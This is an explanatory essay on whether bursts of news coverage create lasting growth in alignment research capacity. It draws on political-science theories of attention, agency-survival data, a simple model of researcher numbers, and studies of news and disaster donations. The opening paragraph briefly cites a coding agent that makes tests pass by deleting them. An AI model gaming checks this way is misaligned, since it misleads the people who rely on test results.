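# Do media attention spikes produce lasting growth in alignment research capacity?

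## What is being asked and how it can be measured

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can comply by deleting the tests, and much of the field's effort goes into detecting, explaining and training away such behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

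AI safety includes alignment but is broader. The Singapore document, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides technical safety research into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, monitoring and controlling it in use, and preparing society for the failures and misuse that happen anyway. It excludes policy research, although some counts of the field include governance. Most figures for the size of "the field" cover AI safety in one of these broad senses, so they overstate how many people work on alignment.

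Both fields are small beside the industry whose products they study. Casper and Mindermann write that investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts. In a field of a few hundred people, one new funder or one large class of students noticeably changes the field's size. A week of front-page coverage reaches more potential donors, students and officials than the field could approach individually. *Keep Making AI Safety News*, a forum post from the spring of 2023, argues that the more people hear about AI safety, the more investors and philanthropists will fund research and the more researchers will want to do it. It also argues that bursts of news are common but sustained attention is rare, and advises safety advocates to accept any media coverage they are offered. A reader objected that attention has not been good for every cause, citing the politicisation of global warming,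 and asked who might try to co-opt the discussion. Neither the post nor the reader offered evidence about which effects of attention remain a few years later.

### Spikes, capacity and lasting growth

An attention spike is a short, sharp rise in news coverage of an issue and public interest in it. Journalism scholars call the news side of this a media storm. *Reap the Wild Wind* (2024), which searches large news archives for storms automatically, uses the intuitive definition of a storm as a dramatic increase in attention to an issue, above the norm, for a limited period. Coverage has to be compared with the norm at the time, because if coverage of AI has climbed for years, a monthly total that was extraordinary at the start may be low by the end. Salience, a related term, means how prominent an issue is in people's minds at a given moment. It can stay high after coverage falls, or never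 rise as much as coverage does.

Research capacity means the trained people, institutions, steady funding and tools that let a field keep producing research. UKCDR, a British group that coordinates funders of development research, gives a similar definition in *What is research capacity strengthening (RCS)?*, which covers the ability and resources of individuals, institutions and systems and includes the word "sustainably". A large grant may not build this capacity. The fund described in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The institute, a government body, thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Whether the £27 million builds capacity depends on whether the people it paid find another post in the field and whether they train anyone else.

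Lasting growth is capacity that stays above what it would have been without the spike, years after attention has faded. Write C₁(t) for the field's capacity t years after a spike, and C₀(t) for the capacity it would have had at the same date with no spike. The effect of the spike is then

E(t) = C₁(t) − C₀(t),

and growth is lasting if E(t) is still above zero at, say, t = 5. Nobody can observe C₀(t), the counterfactual. Most of the disagreements about publicity are at bottom disagreements about its value.

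### Four possible results

A hypothetical field has 500 full-time equivalents (FTE, staffing equal to one person working full time) and adds 50 FTE a year regardless of media coverage. Media attention spikes at year 0. The figures below are invented.

| Years after the spike | No spike | Pulse | Step | Faster growth | Boom and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 550 | 700 | 700 | 580 | 700 |
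| 2 | 600 | 660 | 750 | 660 | 660 |
| 3 | 650 | 650 | 800 | 740 | 600 |
| 5 | 750 | 750 | 900 | 900 | 650 |
| 8 | 900 | 900 | 1,050 | 1,140 | 800 |

In the pulse, publicity brings in 150 extra people, but the gain disappears by the third year. The pulse still adds about 210 person-years of work. In the step, the 150 people stay and the field keeps growing at its old pace from a higher level. Faster growth starts modestly, with 80 people joining each year instead of 50. This might happen if the spike funded a few professorships whose holders then trained students every year. The boom and fall begins like the pulse but ends 100 people below the field's previous growth path. This could happen if, for example, established donors decided that the cause no longer needed them, or a series of weak projects discouraged the next group of students.

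At year 2, three of the four columns are at 660, so an evaluation then could not distinguish a passing pulse from a permanent acceleration or the start of a slump. The step and the faster growth both reach 900 in year 5 and then diverge. In the last column, the field is 30 percent larger in year 5 than when the spike came, so anyone who compared only those two dates would call the spike a success, even though the field has 100 fewer people than it would have had without the spike.

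Statisticians have a standard method for patterns like these. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to judge a policy from measurements that someone repeats at regular intervals before and after it. With T as the time in years from the spike, and X equal to 0 before the spike and 1 after it, their basic model is

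Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX.

Y is the outcome, in this case headcount. β₀ is the starting level (500 in the example) and β₁ is the existing trend (50 a year). β₂ is a jump in level, which is 150 in the step case and zero in the faster-growth case. β₃ is a change in slope, which is zero in the step case and 30 in the faster-growth case. A pulse needs an extra term for a temporary change, and a boom and fall needs terms for both a temporary rise and a permanent drop. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected shape beforehand, based on what is known about the mechanism, because an analyst who picks whichever shape fits best will sometimes mistake chance fluctuations for an effect.

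Their worked example also suggests how hard the alignment case is. It uses 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions to study Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The admissions were for acute coronary events, which respond quickly to changes in smoke exposure. They note that lung cancer would have been a poorer choice because smoke affects it after a long and variable delay. The number of trained researchers would also respond slowly to media attention, since a doctorate takes several years, and yearly headcounts give only a handful of data points after any recent spike. Applications to a training course respond much faster, but they measure interest rather than capacity.

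### What can be counted

Media attention is usually measured by counting news articles or searches. Article counts depend on which outlets an archive holds and on the search terms used. A search for "alignment" also returns articles about car wheels and party politics, while a search for "AI safety" misses a story about a rogue chatbot if the story never uses the phrase. For search data, Google Trends takes a sample of searches, divides those for a topic by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The index therefore measures relative popularity rather than the number of people searching, and a large later spike can make an earlier one look flat on the same chart. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, warn that some queries yield low-quality data from which users easily draw mistaken conclusions. Search data also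 doesn't show why people searched, which may be out of fear, for homework or because they are interested in technology shares.

Funding responds quickly to media attention and leaves records, but the records mix pledges with payments. A list may show a five-year pledge as if the whole sum arrived in the first year. *Climate Change* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found a similar problem in federal climate funding. Official reports gave budget authority, the funding Congress had made available, when Congress had asked for the amounts agencies actually spent or committed. Funding is also a poor measure of staffing when salaries are rising, because the same grant then pays for fewer people.

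Headcounts come closer to measuring capacity, but they depend on whom they include. A list of organisations that call themselves AI safety groups omits university laboratories that do similar work under another name, and it includes staff at the listed groups who do other work. A steady total can also hide heavy turnover. Counts of institutions are easier to compile but even cruder. A two-person charity and a government institute with a hundred staff each count as one, and foundings attract more notice than closures.

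Paper counts measure research output rather than the capacity to sustain it. Papers also appear well after the work begins, so those published in the year after a spike partly reflect decisions researchers made before it. Counts of conference papers also leave out the reports and online posts where much safety research is published.

The closest measure of lasting growth is the share of newcomers who still work in the field after some years, but it also takes the longest to obtain. People who have left are the hardest to trace and probably the least likely to answer a survey. Even if every newcomer stayed, that would not show whether they came because of the publicity or would have come anyway.

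These all measure quantity. They don't measure targeting, which is how well new money and people match the problems that most need work. Targeting can get worse even as a field doubles in size. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of AI safety tests, argues that researchers should anticipate how risks will change as models improve when they choose problems, because some problems will go away and others will worsen. If fifty people join in a hurry and choose a problem that the next generation of models would have solved anyway, they raise every count but contribute little.

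### Relabelling

Relabelling means renaming existing work to fit a newly popular topic, which makes a field appear to grow. Funding totals and paper counts are especially vulnerable to it because people choose grant and paper titles with an audience in mind.

US climate funding is the best-documented official case. Reported federal spending rose from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004, or by 55 percent after inflation, but the Government Accountability Office could not establish how much of the increase was actual growth in spending. The Office of Management and Budget, which compiled the figures, had added accounts to the technology category without explaining whether they were new programmes or old ones counted for the first time. The 2003 figures also included $83 million of military research, with no comparable entry in earlier years. Reported technology funding grew by 143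 percent after inflation over the whole period, while science funding, for which two sets of official totals broadly agreed, grew by 9 percent.

GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) revisited the subject by reviewing the budget documents of six agencies. Only 18 of 533 programmes had climate change as their primary purpose, and those 18 accounted for about 6 percent of the agencies' reported climate funding. The rest went to programmes that also had other goals, such as nuclear energy research. Counting these programmes is not necessarily dishonest, since nuclear power does affect emissions. But total reported funding can rise because agencies start new work or because they apply the climate label more widely, and the total alone does not show which happened.

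Scientists also relabel existing work to fit popular topics. In *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), the nanotechnology author Mark Ratner complains of researchers who relabelled their small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science as "nano". *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on a physicist's blog, considers what would happen if the same word came to doom a grant application. The blogger's first thought was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work again. Likewise, when a topic becomes popular, a project that would have gone ahead anyway under a different title adds nothing to capacity.

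*Safetywashing* describes two ways the "AI safety" label spreads. Work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often counts as safety research by default, and companies present capability gains as safety gains by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. Redirection differs from this relabelling because the research itself changes, as when a specialist in image recognition stops that work to study deception in language models, even if their laboratory and salary stay the same. Counting every familiar name as relabelling would miss this change.

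### Separating attention from events

Even if the counts were accurate and free of relabelling, growth after a spike may not have been caused by the spike. A deadly epidemic gets heavy press coverage, but it also puts many people in hospital, alarms health ministries and gives virologists an urgent problem, so research funding would probably rise even with little coverage. Similarly, a much more capable AI model makes headlines, but it also gives researchers a new system to experiment on, brings in revenue that companies can use to hire safety staff, and worries some users who have read nothing about it. Statisticians call such an event a confounder because it contributes to both the coverage and the growth.

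The invented field shows how large the error can be. In the step column, it grows from 500 to 900 people in five years. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 400 newcomers count as the spike's effect. If the old trend had continued, 250 of them would have joined anyway, which leaves 150. If the new model would have drawn 100 of those with only routine coverage, publicity accounts for the other 50.

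Even that division needs care, because a donor may learn of the model only from the news, in which case the donation should count as an effect of publicity. The relevant comparison is with a world that has the same model but ordinary coverage of it. Growth in capacity can also cause a spike, because a larger field has more people to sign open letters, brief reporters and publish worrying results. A single spike also tends to prompt several responses. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* makes this point about public policy, where a highly publicised incident may lead to numerous reforms at roughly the same time and no one can then isolate the effect of any single reform.

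A trend line through the years before the spike is therefore a weak estimate of C₀(t). *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, a study of a funding reform in Ireland, warns that a time series without a control group can overestimate an effect. The remedies Lopez Bernal and colleagues list include a comparison group not exposed to the intervention, an intervention that starts at different times in different places, and an intervention that is later withdrawn. For publicity, the ideal comparison would be between two equally serious events, one of which happened to fall on a crowded news day. This would be a natural experiment, which uses chance circumstances in place of random assignment.

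Alignment offers few such accidents. A control might be another branch of computer science that the same models transformed without public alarm, or a country whose press took little interest. But the other branch may lose people to alignment, which would exaggerate the contrast, and researchers and money move between countries. Attention does fade by itself, a pattern Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle. If capacity then holds up, the spike may have had a lasting effect, or the models that caused the spike may have kept improving.

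The existing evidence only partly meets these conditions. Natural experiments on charitable giving come closest to isolating the effect of news coverage, and statistical studies of grants trace how scientists respond to new funding. Theory and the histories of AIDS research, climate science and other fields cover the longer periods over which institutions form or disappear. For alignment, there are counts of people and papers, grant records, surveys and training programme records, all from a period when AI itself was changing quickly.

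## Theories of what remains after public attention fades

Most theories about what happens after public attention fades come from political science and deal more with governments than with laboratories. The best known is in Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs, an American economist, saw that public interest in the environment had surged much faster than the environment had changed, and asked how long that interest would last.

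### The issue-attention cycle

Downs thought that many domestic problems in the United States pass through five stages, almost always in the same order. In the pre-problem stage, the problem already exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, causes sudden alarm and confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much money a solution would take and that large groups who benefit from the present arrangement would have to make sacrifices. Drivers, for instance, cause much of the smog but want to keep their cars. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its own second stage. In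 the final, post-problem stage, the issue receives little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Downs says that any new institutions, programmes and policies produced at the peak of the cycle "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore receive more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover. If Downs is right, the work that attention supports falls only part of the way back to its earlier level, although writers who cite the cycle usually focus on the decline.

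Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed about a decade of opinion polls on the environment. People had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but they still supported environmental protection, which shows that a cause can keep public support after attention fades.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, and to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Misaligned AI fits this description only partly. It has directly harmed few people so far, and many people benefit from AI. But AI companies keep releasing new systems and reporters keep finding new incidents, so interest may revive more often than it did for poverty or smog. Downs also believed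 that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, which is doubtful for a technology whose capabilities grow every year.

### Whether the institutions survive

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. Peters and Hogwood used the government's official manual to code 2,071 organisational changes between March 1933 and July 1982 by policy area, decade and type. The types were initiation (a completely new organisation), succession (a new organisation replacing one with a similar task or clientele) and termination (abolition without a replacement).

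Almost every policy area had a clear peak in organisational activity. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s and welfare in the 1960s. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with public concern, using 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The answers covered twelve policy areas. In seven, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. Only in social welfare did it peak earlier. The match was looser for new organisations alone, whose peak came in the same decade as public concern in five areas, later in four and earlier in three. Because the comparison is by decade, an agency founded in 1961 and a wave of concern in 1969 also count as simultaneous, although the concern cannot have caused the founding.

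Peters and Hogwood report that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, which they take as support for Downs. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the later periods are longer, which gave changes more time to accumulate. Their 1930s begin in March 1933, and their 1970s run to the middle of 1982. Dividing their counts by the years covered shows higher activity after the peak in defence, international affairs and welfare, but lower activity in housing and transport. Activity also includes closures and reorganisations, so a busy decade may be one in which the government is taking apart what it built earlier.

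Much of the change that followed a wave of foundings was the replacement of existing organisations. In commerce, these successions made up 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood give as one reason that governments make mistakes when they do a great deal quickly, and later have to find a better arrangement. Some organisations also outlast the problem they were set up to address, as certain defence bodies did after the Second World War.

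Downs's own example of a persistent institution, the Office of Economic Opportunity, met a similar fate. It was founded in 1964 to run much of President Johnson's War on Poverty, and it still existed when Downs wrote, although poverty had faded as a public issue. The Nixon administration tried to dismantle it the year after his article appeared. Congress replaced it with a smaller agency, which the Reagan administration closed in 1981, less than two decades after the peak of attention, with the loss of about 1,000 jobs. Most of the office's programmes continued in other departments, including Head Start, which provides preschool education.

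This was fairly ordinary for a federal agency. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, traced 426 US agencies created since 1946 and found that 251, about 59 percent, had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it lost its name, location and function, even if its staff and some of its tasks moved elsewhere, as they often did. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found agencies much more durable, but it looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, and so missed those that opened and closed in between. A history of alignment that starts from today's institutions would also miss those that have already closed.

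Politics strongly influenced which agencies survived. An agency's yearly risk of closure rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. Agencies that Congress had created by law faced about half the risk of those created by executive order or similar action. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that missing performance targets did not raise the risk of closure. Ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, especially those getting a lot of media attention. Publicity can therefore contribute to the closure of an institution it helped create.

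Lewis excluded research bodies, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, so the 59 percent figure does not apply directly to research institutes. The result still rules out a strong reading of "almost always persist". Founding an institution at the peak of public attention does not guarantee lasting capacity, and its legal basis and political support affect how long it survives.

### Windows and bursts

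The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why some surges of attention produce a policy and others produce nothing. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that he rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, ask for options and then choose the best one. He described three separate streams instead. In the problem stream, attention moves quickly from one issue to another. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups spend years working on proposals until they are technically workable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream determines whether those in power have the motive and the opportunity to act. Major change requires all three to come together during a window of opportunity. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting, and most close before anyone uses them.

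Public attention fades before people can design a good policy, so a proposal has to exist before the policy window opens. In Kingdon's account, advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. In a research field, this would mean that a funder with a tested grant programme or a university with a costed plan for an institute can use a month of public alarm, while a group that starts drafting during that month will probably finish too late. When a new institute follows a spike in attention, years of earlier preparation may therefore have contributed as much as the media coverage.

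Kingdon's theory is a limited guide to lasting growth because it largely ends when a government adopts a policy, and so does not explain whether the policy survives. It is also hard to test, because an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political motive after the event. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the theory, call it a flexible metaphor and ask whether researchers can measure its parts precisely. They judge that few of the 311 substantial applications counted for 2000 to 2014 stay faithful to Kingdon's original concepts.

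Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a third account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed its name, punctuated equilibrium, from evolutionary biology because policy stays nearly constant for long periods and then changes abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, which sets out the theory, attributes both patterns to the limited attention of governments. While an issue looks technical, a small group of specialists and officials can manage it with little interference. Once people see it as a major political question, other committees, agencies and courts take it up, and the old arrangement may collapse. Attention then moves on, and the new arrangement can become stable in turn.

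Punctuated equilibrium differs from Downs's account mainly in where things settle. Downs's post-problem stage is a partial decline from a peak, whereas in punctuated equilibrium attention may return to its old level while policy stays at its new one, as in the step described earlier for the hypothetical field of 500. The new policy level can also be lower than the old one, since a burst of hostile attention can destroy a programme that an earlier, friendlier burst created.

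### A test with media storms

*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) tested part of this theory by comparing 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006. It defined a media storm as coverage of a topic that rises by at least 150 percent in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page and stays that high for at least a week. Sixty-one domestic storms met this definition, including coverage of Hurricane Katrina and the shooting at Columbine High School.

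They expected Congress to respond weakly to ordinary news and strongly to media storms. Committees can hold only a limited number of hearings and cannot hold a fraction of one, so they overlook minor signals. When coverage surges, politicians see one another taking up the topic and rush to join in.

The main result comes from a regression on 16 policy topics, month by month. Leaving out the control variables, it is

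H = 0.26M − 2.40S + 0.13MS.

Walgrave and colleagues compared a topic's share of each month's congressional hearings with its average share of the front page over the previous three months. When no media storm occurred in those three months, one extra percentage point of front-page coverage is associated with 0.26 points more of the hearings. When a storm occurred in one of them, it is associated with 0.39 points more, an increase about 50% larger. They conclude that Congress reacts disproportionately once news coverage passes a threshold.

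The middle term, which the paper discusses only briefly, reduces the practical size of the effect because storm months start from a lower base. At equal coverage, the equation predicts more hearings with one storm than without only if the topic averaged above about 18 percent of the front page for three months (2.40 divided by 0.13, before rounding). A storm that lasted a week or two and then vanished would usually leave the average well below that. The statistical evidence for a steeper slope is fairly good, but the evidence that a typical storm produces more hearings than its volume of coverage would produce anyway is poor.

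The full equation also includes the previous month's hearings, with a coefficient of about 0.05. Other things equal, ten extra percentage points of hearings in one month are followed by only about half an extra point in the next. Hearings therefore persist very little from month to month, although Walgrave and colleagues describe political attention as sticky. Their data do not cover the laws or agencies that a hearing may lead to, which can last for decades. They also do not claim that coverage has an effect separate from the events it reports.

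### A stock-and-flow model of researchers

These theories explain why governments act, and they leave open how many researchers would remain ten years later. A stock-and-flow model, which tracks a quantity through what enters and leaves it, helps with that question. Let N(t) be the number of researchers in year t. A share a of them leaves the field each year. Each existing researcher trains r new ones a year who then join the field, so r = 0.05 means one new researcher a year for every twenty already there. Another b people arrive from outside in an ordinary year. Then

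N(t + 1) = (1 − a + r)N(t) + b.

Suppose a spike brings in 200 extra people in year 0. As before, the spike's effect is the difference between the field's size with it and without it. The ordinary arrivals b cancel out, so after T years the effect is

E(T) = 200(1 − a + r)^T.

The table uses a = 0.10, so that a tenth of researchers leave each year. The numbers are illustrative.

| New researchers trained per existing one per year (r) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
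|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118 | 70 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 155 | 120 | 72 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.15 | 255 | 326 | 531 |

Whatever its initial size, the group that a spike brings in will keep growing if researchers train newcomers at a higher rate (r) than they leave the field (a), and will dwindle towards nothing if r is lower than a. For a spike of 200 entrants, a moderate increase in training, from one newcomer a year per twenty researchers to three, raises the number of researchers after ten years from 120 to 326. A spike that fades may still be worth having, because even with no training the 200 entrants contribute about 1,300 person-years of work in their first decade.

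The top growth rate is too high for most fields, since newcomers cannot supervise anyone at first. If the 200 entrants train nobody for five years and then train at a rate of 0.15, the ten-year figure is 151 instead of 326. r should also count only people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, which excludes students whom a new supervisor takes from a colleague.

The leaving rate depends heavily on how funders pay people. Suppose nobody trains successors, the 200 entrants have three-year grants, and half of those remaining leave in the fourth year, when the grants end. If the usual tenth leave in each of the other nine years, 39 remain after ten years instead of 70. Permanent posts lower the leaving rate. If they halve it to 0.05, even the modest training rate of 0.05 keeps the number of extra researchers at 200 indefinitely.

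The model's constant rates are a simplification. People who came because of a headline may leave sooner than people who had planned the career for years, and training slows when jobs are scarce. Growth of 5 percent a year also cannot continue forever, because funding for salaries is limited. The model is much more useful for comparing spikes that differ in training and turnover than for forecasting headcount.

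### When there are too few mentors

So far the model assumes that all 200 people can enter the field. Absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers, or the amount of money, that a field can use well at once. In research, it depends largely on experienced people who can supervise a project, notice when it is going wrong, and tell a promising idea from one already tried and abandoned. Several alignment training programmes, for instance, pair newcomers with established researchers and can take only as many newcomers as those researchers will supervise.

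Let M now stand for the number of mentors and k for the newcomers each can take in a year, which gives kM places. If D suitable people apply in an ordinary year and a spike brings S more, the number of extra entrants is

min(D + S, kM) − min(D, kM),

where min means the smaller of the two values in brackets. Take a field with 60 mentors who can each supervise two newcomers, and 80 suitable applicants in an ordinary year. It has 120 places, 40 of them empty. A spike brings 200 more applicants. Only 40 extra people get in, and the field turns away the other 160, or 80 percent of the spike. With a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, those 40 become 24 after ten years, where an unlimited intake would have left 120. If the field had been full before the spike, the number of entrants would not rise at all, although it could choose better ones.

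Some of the 160 applicants without a place might try again. If half of those still without a place give up each year, 40 more enter in the second year and 20 in the third. The spike then adds 100 people, half as many as it could have. Applicants' persistence therefore matters as much as their enthusiasm, and anything that keeps them interested for a year or two, such as a part-time course or a small travel grant, reduces the loss.

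A field can also ignore the cap of two newcomers per mentor and divide all 280 applicants among its 60 mentors, which gives each mentor nearly five. Headcount jumps, so an evaluation after one year would look excellent. But each newcomer gets less supervision, more of them probably leave, and the mentors have less time for their own research. Similarly, a funder with a handful of staff can read only so many proposals carefully, so if its budget triples in a month, it may give a few large grants to organisations it already knows, accept weaker proposals or hold the money back. Holding the money back may be the best option if the delay allows the funder to hire and the field to train supervisors.

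Mentors gained from one spike can also help the field absorb more people from the next. Suppose the same field has 100 mentors when a second spike arrives, again with 80 ordinary applicants and 200 extra ones. With 200 places, it can take the ordinary applicants and 120 of the extra ones, three times as many extra people as before. A first spike that seems wasted for years may therefore still have been useful if it produced those additional mentors.

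### What the theories predict

The theories and the model together imply that a spike has lasting effects where it creates institutions, permanent posts and people who train others. Institutions and posts lower the leaving rate, and trainers increase the number of both successors and places. Money raised during a spike should therefore have a more lasting effect if it funds professorships and supervisors than if the same sum funds workshops, prizes and one-year fellowships, even if the latter attract more people in the first year. On Kingdon's account, which of these gets funded depends partly on work done before the spike, since a field with no plan ready will tend to spend money on whatever it can organise quickly.

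Records can show whether these predictions hold. If a spike paid mainly for temporary posts, headcount should drop when the first grants end, usually two to five years later, rather than when media coverage fades. Growth should be slower in places where mentors already had no room for more trainees. Institutions with a basis in law should outlast those that one minister or donor set up alone. If fields with many new posts and trainers shrink back as quickly as fields with few, the model is wrong that posts and trainers help growth last.

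Permanent institutions can keep researchers on the wrong problems. An institute founded to study whatever problem alarmed the public at the time may keep its staff on that problem long after it has become easy. In that case, the frequent reorganisations that Peters and Hogwood found would help, provided the researchers stay in the field when their institution changes its task.

Surviving institutions are also weaker evidence that attention has lasting effects than they appear, because governments and universities are more willing to create permanent posts for problems they expect to last. Between 1988 and 1990, climate science gained an intergovernmental panel and a legally mandated US research programme. The planet kept warming, which would have prompted some of the later research without either body.

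## Natural experiments on news coverage and donations

Disaster relief allows a cleaner test of publicity than climate science does, because floods and earthquakes strike regardless of what else is in the news. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, in a quieter news week, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster within two days, and its victims received American aid, but he made no declaration for the 1999 storm and no American aid followed.

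### Crowded news days and disaster relief

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, begin with these two storms and then look for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They measure whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave any relief, which it did in 19 percent of cases. The main American networks' evening news covered about a tenth of the disasters.

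Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief. The gap shrinks to between 13 and 16 points after adjusting for the number of people killed and affected. Even the smaller gap may reflect differences in severity that those counts miss, so Eisensee and Strömberg used two measures of competing news that should be unrelated to how severe a disaster is. One was whether the disaster coincided with any of 18 Olympic Games. The other, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

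When the top three news stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to receive US relief. During the Olympics, a disaster was 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day.

If competing news affects relief only by reducing coverage of the disaster, the effect of coverage is the change in relief divided by the change in coverage. Using news pressure as the measure of competing news, that is 3 divided by 4, or about 75 points. The fuller estimate, which combines both measures, is 68 points with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20. The estimate applies only to borderline disasters, those that networks cover only on slow news days.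 The largest disasters get relief regardless of coverage, and most small ones never get it. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The division would be misleading if busy news days also distracted the officials who decide on relief. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this by leaving out the four most political Olympics and, separately, the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure. The estimates stayed similar, although the second check made them much less precise. Few studies of media influence have a stronger claim to have separated the effect of coverage from the effect of the event itself.

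The outcome is recorded only as a yes or no, and a yes could involve little money. At the time, a declaration let an ambassador spend up to $25,000, and anything more needed Washington's approval. The results also don't show whether total relief went up. If the office had a fixed budget for the year, relief for a televised flood may have reduced relief for another disaster.

The networks also covered some kinds of disaster more than others, reporting around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage, and that an African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one. Since coverage affects relief, aid was poorly targeted, going disproportionately to the kinds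 of disaster the networks were more likely to cover.

### Minutes of television after the 2004 tsunami

Private donors respond to coverage too. Brown and Minty (2006), in *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, studied donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed about 230,000 people. They asked three dozen US relief charities for their daily online receipts, and eight agreed. They compared 100 days of receipts with the tsunami's airtime on three networks' evening news and the length of articles in two newspapers, controlling for the time since the disaster, a tax deadline and differences between the charities.

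Each extra minute of television news was associated with a rise in that day's donations equal to 13.2 percent of the daily average, or about $9,600 for a typical charity in the sample. A 700-word newspaper article was associated with a rise of 18.2 percent.

Events such as an aftershock or a visit by two former presidents could have increased both coverage of the tsunami and donations. As a check, Brown and Minty used coverage of the Iraq war and the number of US military deaths there as sources of competing news, and the estimate barely changed. These are less reliable instruments than the Olympics, because war news may directly affect how generous people feel. The study also covers only one disaster, which was exceptional because it struck a region popular with tourists, during the holidays and five days before the end of the American tax year.

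The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Drives Disaster Donations* (2008) compares the $1.92 billion that Americans gave after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami with the $150 million they gave after the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan. News coverage probably explains part of the gap, but the two disasters also differed in many other ways.

Gifts declined quickly even when coverage held steady. In Brown and Minty's model, gifts fell by 13.5 percent of the daily average between the ninth and tenth days. Keeping gifts level at that point took about one more minute of television coverage each evening. Television coverage had no detectable effect on gifts to two of the eight charities, and for another, more coverage went with slightly lower gifts, perhaps because its usual supporters gave elsewhere.

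The type of story may matter too. Brown and Wong, in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*, studied donations after the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar. Stories about events increased same-day donations, while stories about institutions and human-interest stories had no discernible effect. An earthquake in China that month also appeared to compete with the cyclone for donations. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a profile of a research institute would bring in less money than news of an accident, even at the same length.

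### Whether the money is additional

A gift made on the day of a broadcast may not add to total giving over the longer run. The donor may have planned to give the same sum to the same charity a month later, which is called time shifting, or may have diverted the money from another charity. Brown and Minty's daily totals for relief agencies cannot show whether either happened.

Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, examined 4.5 million donations made between June 2009 and July 2014 by 107,559 account holders at the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation whose accounts let people give to any charity they choose. The donations went to more than 80,000 charities. During those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, an alliance of thirteen aid charities, launched six national appeals on television and radio. The table compares weekly giving after an appeal with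 its usual level, averaged over the six appeals.

| Weeks after the appeal | The committee and its 13 members | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 381 percent higher | 10 percent higher |
| 5–9 | 54 percent higher | lower than usual |
| 10–14 | 12 percent higher | close to usual |
| 15–19 | close to usual | close to usual |
| All 20 weeks | 71 percent higher | no overall change |

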